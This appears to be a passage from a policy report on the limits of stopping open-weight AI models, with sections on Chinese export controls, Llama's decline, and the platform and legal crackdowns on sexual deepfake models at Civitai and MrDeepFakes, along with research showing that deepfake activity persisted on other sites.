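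Webster argues that Beijing has the power to stop Chinese AI companies from releasing their models' parameters, but evidently didn't consider models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have given China influence and put Chinese technology into products around the world. They also attract investment and staff to companies that have too few chips to serve many customers themselves. Webster thinks the threat of cyberattacks on China could change the government's mind, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because surveillance would make any large attempt to organise online easy to trace.

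By July, Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that technology that is already public is exempt. The exemption is realistic because an export rule can't recall a published file. Nine days later, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that state media said the two companies could take their models abroad.

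Meta's decline suggests what would happen if the supply stopped. Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025. Llama 4 disappointed users that spring, and by August Llama models were no longer among the ten most used models that OpenRouter reports each month. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter an unreliable guide because its users and its choice of models are limited, but its customers who wanted the strongest open model evidently switched within months. Developers who had built on Llama left more slowly, and about 11% of new derivatives were still based on it in February 2026.

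If all nine Chinese companies stopped at once, people would probably keep using their existing models for everyday tasks for years, while those who needed the best performance moved to closed services or to whoever was still publishing. American developers could meet some of the demand. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the next model in its size class. But none of the twelve strongest large released models is American, and few other developers could pay for training runs of that size. A halt would also have to be nearly complete, because model parameters leaked by a single employee would spread as fast as an official release.

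### Civitai and the ban on models of real people

Nobody has yet stopped the leading developers from publishing models, but companies and legislators have pressured the sites that share models and images. The best-documented campaign is against sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, nearly all of them women, made without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the trade in deepfake models before the crackdown.

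Most such models are *adapters*, small files that modify a base model's output and are useless without it. With an adapter for a particular woman, an image generator will draw her in any scene. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a well-equipped home computer. The base model's developer can't prevent this, because users can retrain a downloaded copy.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, with almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024. Some targeted people who were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues also classified by hand 15,349 versions of two popular image generators on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found 2,081 deepfake models, of which 1,884 (about 91%) were on Civitai. The comparison covers only two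 sites and uses a different popularity threshold for each, but the gap is very large. Civitai had searchable tags and an audience looking for such models. Its rules banned suggestive images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them.

In 2025, mainstream payment processors withdrew from Civitai, which turned to cryptocurrency and banned deepfake content of real people. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), investigators found that users had then moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, roughly one in seven of those Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Hugging Face also prohibits sexual material of real people without their consent, but enforcement relies on reports and on moderators who cover millions of files.

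This was at most a partial regrouping. Some users kept the models available on the next largest library, but nobody has published download counts that would show whether Civitai's audience moved there. Neither site could delete the copies people had already made in the 15 million earlier downloads.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing sexual deepfakes, opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018. It closed on 5 May 2025, with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request. It is unclear whether the bill caused the closure.

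Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three other sites (the message board 4chan and two forums they did not name) from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted so that its weekly posts had followed the same path as the deepfake section's before the bill passed. They estimated the effect as the difference between the two afterwards.

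Activity rose on all three sites. One forum's deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to its comparison. The other forum's section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts and 11 contributors a week. 4chan's board for "adult requests" gained about 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 of its threads, 86% began with a request for a sexual deepfake, and many of the targets were girlfriends, classmates or colleagues.

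These results are strong evidence that the crackdown didn't reduce deepfake activity on the three sites, but weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes' users moved there, because no data track individuals between sites. The first forum's rise also began in March, around a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April.

The size of the increase also suggests that displacement explains only a small part of it. MrDeepFakes had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week. If every contributor had moved to the first forum and kept posting at that rate, their posts would account for less than a fifth of its gain, though MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average in its last year. Better and cheaper tools probably brought in many new people.

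MrDeepFakes was well known, but both forums had already attracted more contributors and more posts of this kind by the time it closed. No single successor stood out afterward, but the study covers only three sites, so a new hub could have formed elsewhere.

### Where pressure can still work

Training strong base models is the clearest target for enforcement, because few organisations can do it and everyone who adapts or distils a model depends on their work. But stopping a company from publishing affects only its future models. Those already public will remain useful until something much better replaces them.

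Removing models from hosting sites also helps, but less. Hugging Face can delete a model within minutes, which keeps it from casual users who don't know where else to look. Determined users can put the files on another site or share them as a torrent. Deletion works best soon after release, before many people have copies. Later deletion still helps someone depicted in a deepfake model, because fewer strangers will come across it.

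Pressure on payments affects the companies that run large sites more than the people who upload models to them. Users had tipped the makers of Civitai's celebrity models only about $1,500 in total, and half of the uploaders had shared just one model. Most were evidently not uploading for money, so cutting off payments would give few of them a reason to stop.

When someone runs an existing copy of a model, authorities have no comparable target. Running it requires no account, seller or payment, and a small model on a home computer uses no more electricity than a video game. The largest models are a partial exception because they need dozens of expensive chips. Authorities could look for companies that rent out these chips, but they would have to do so in every country where such companies operate.
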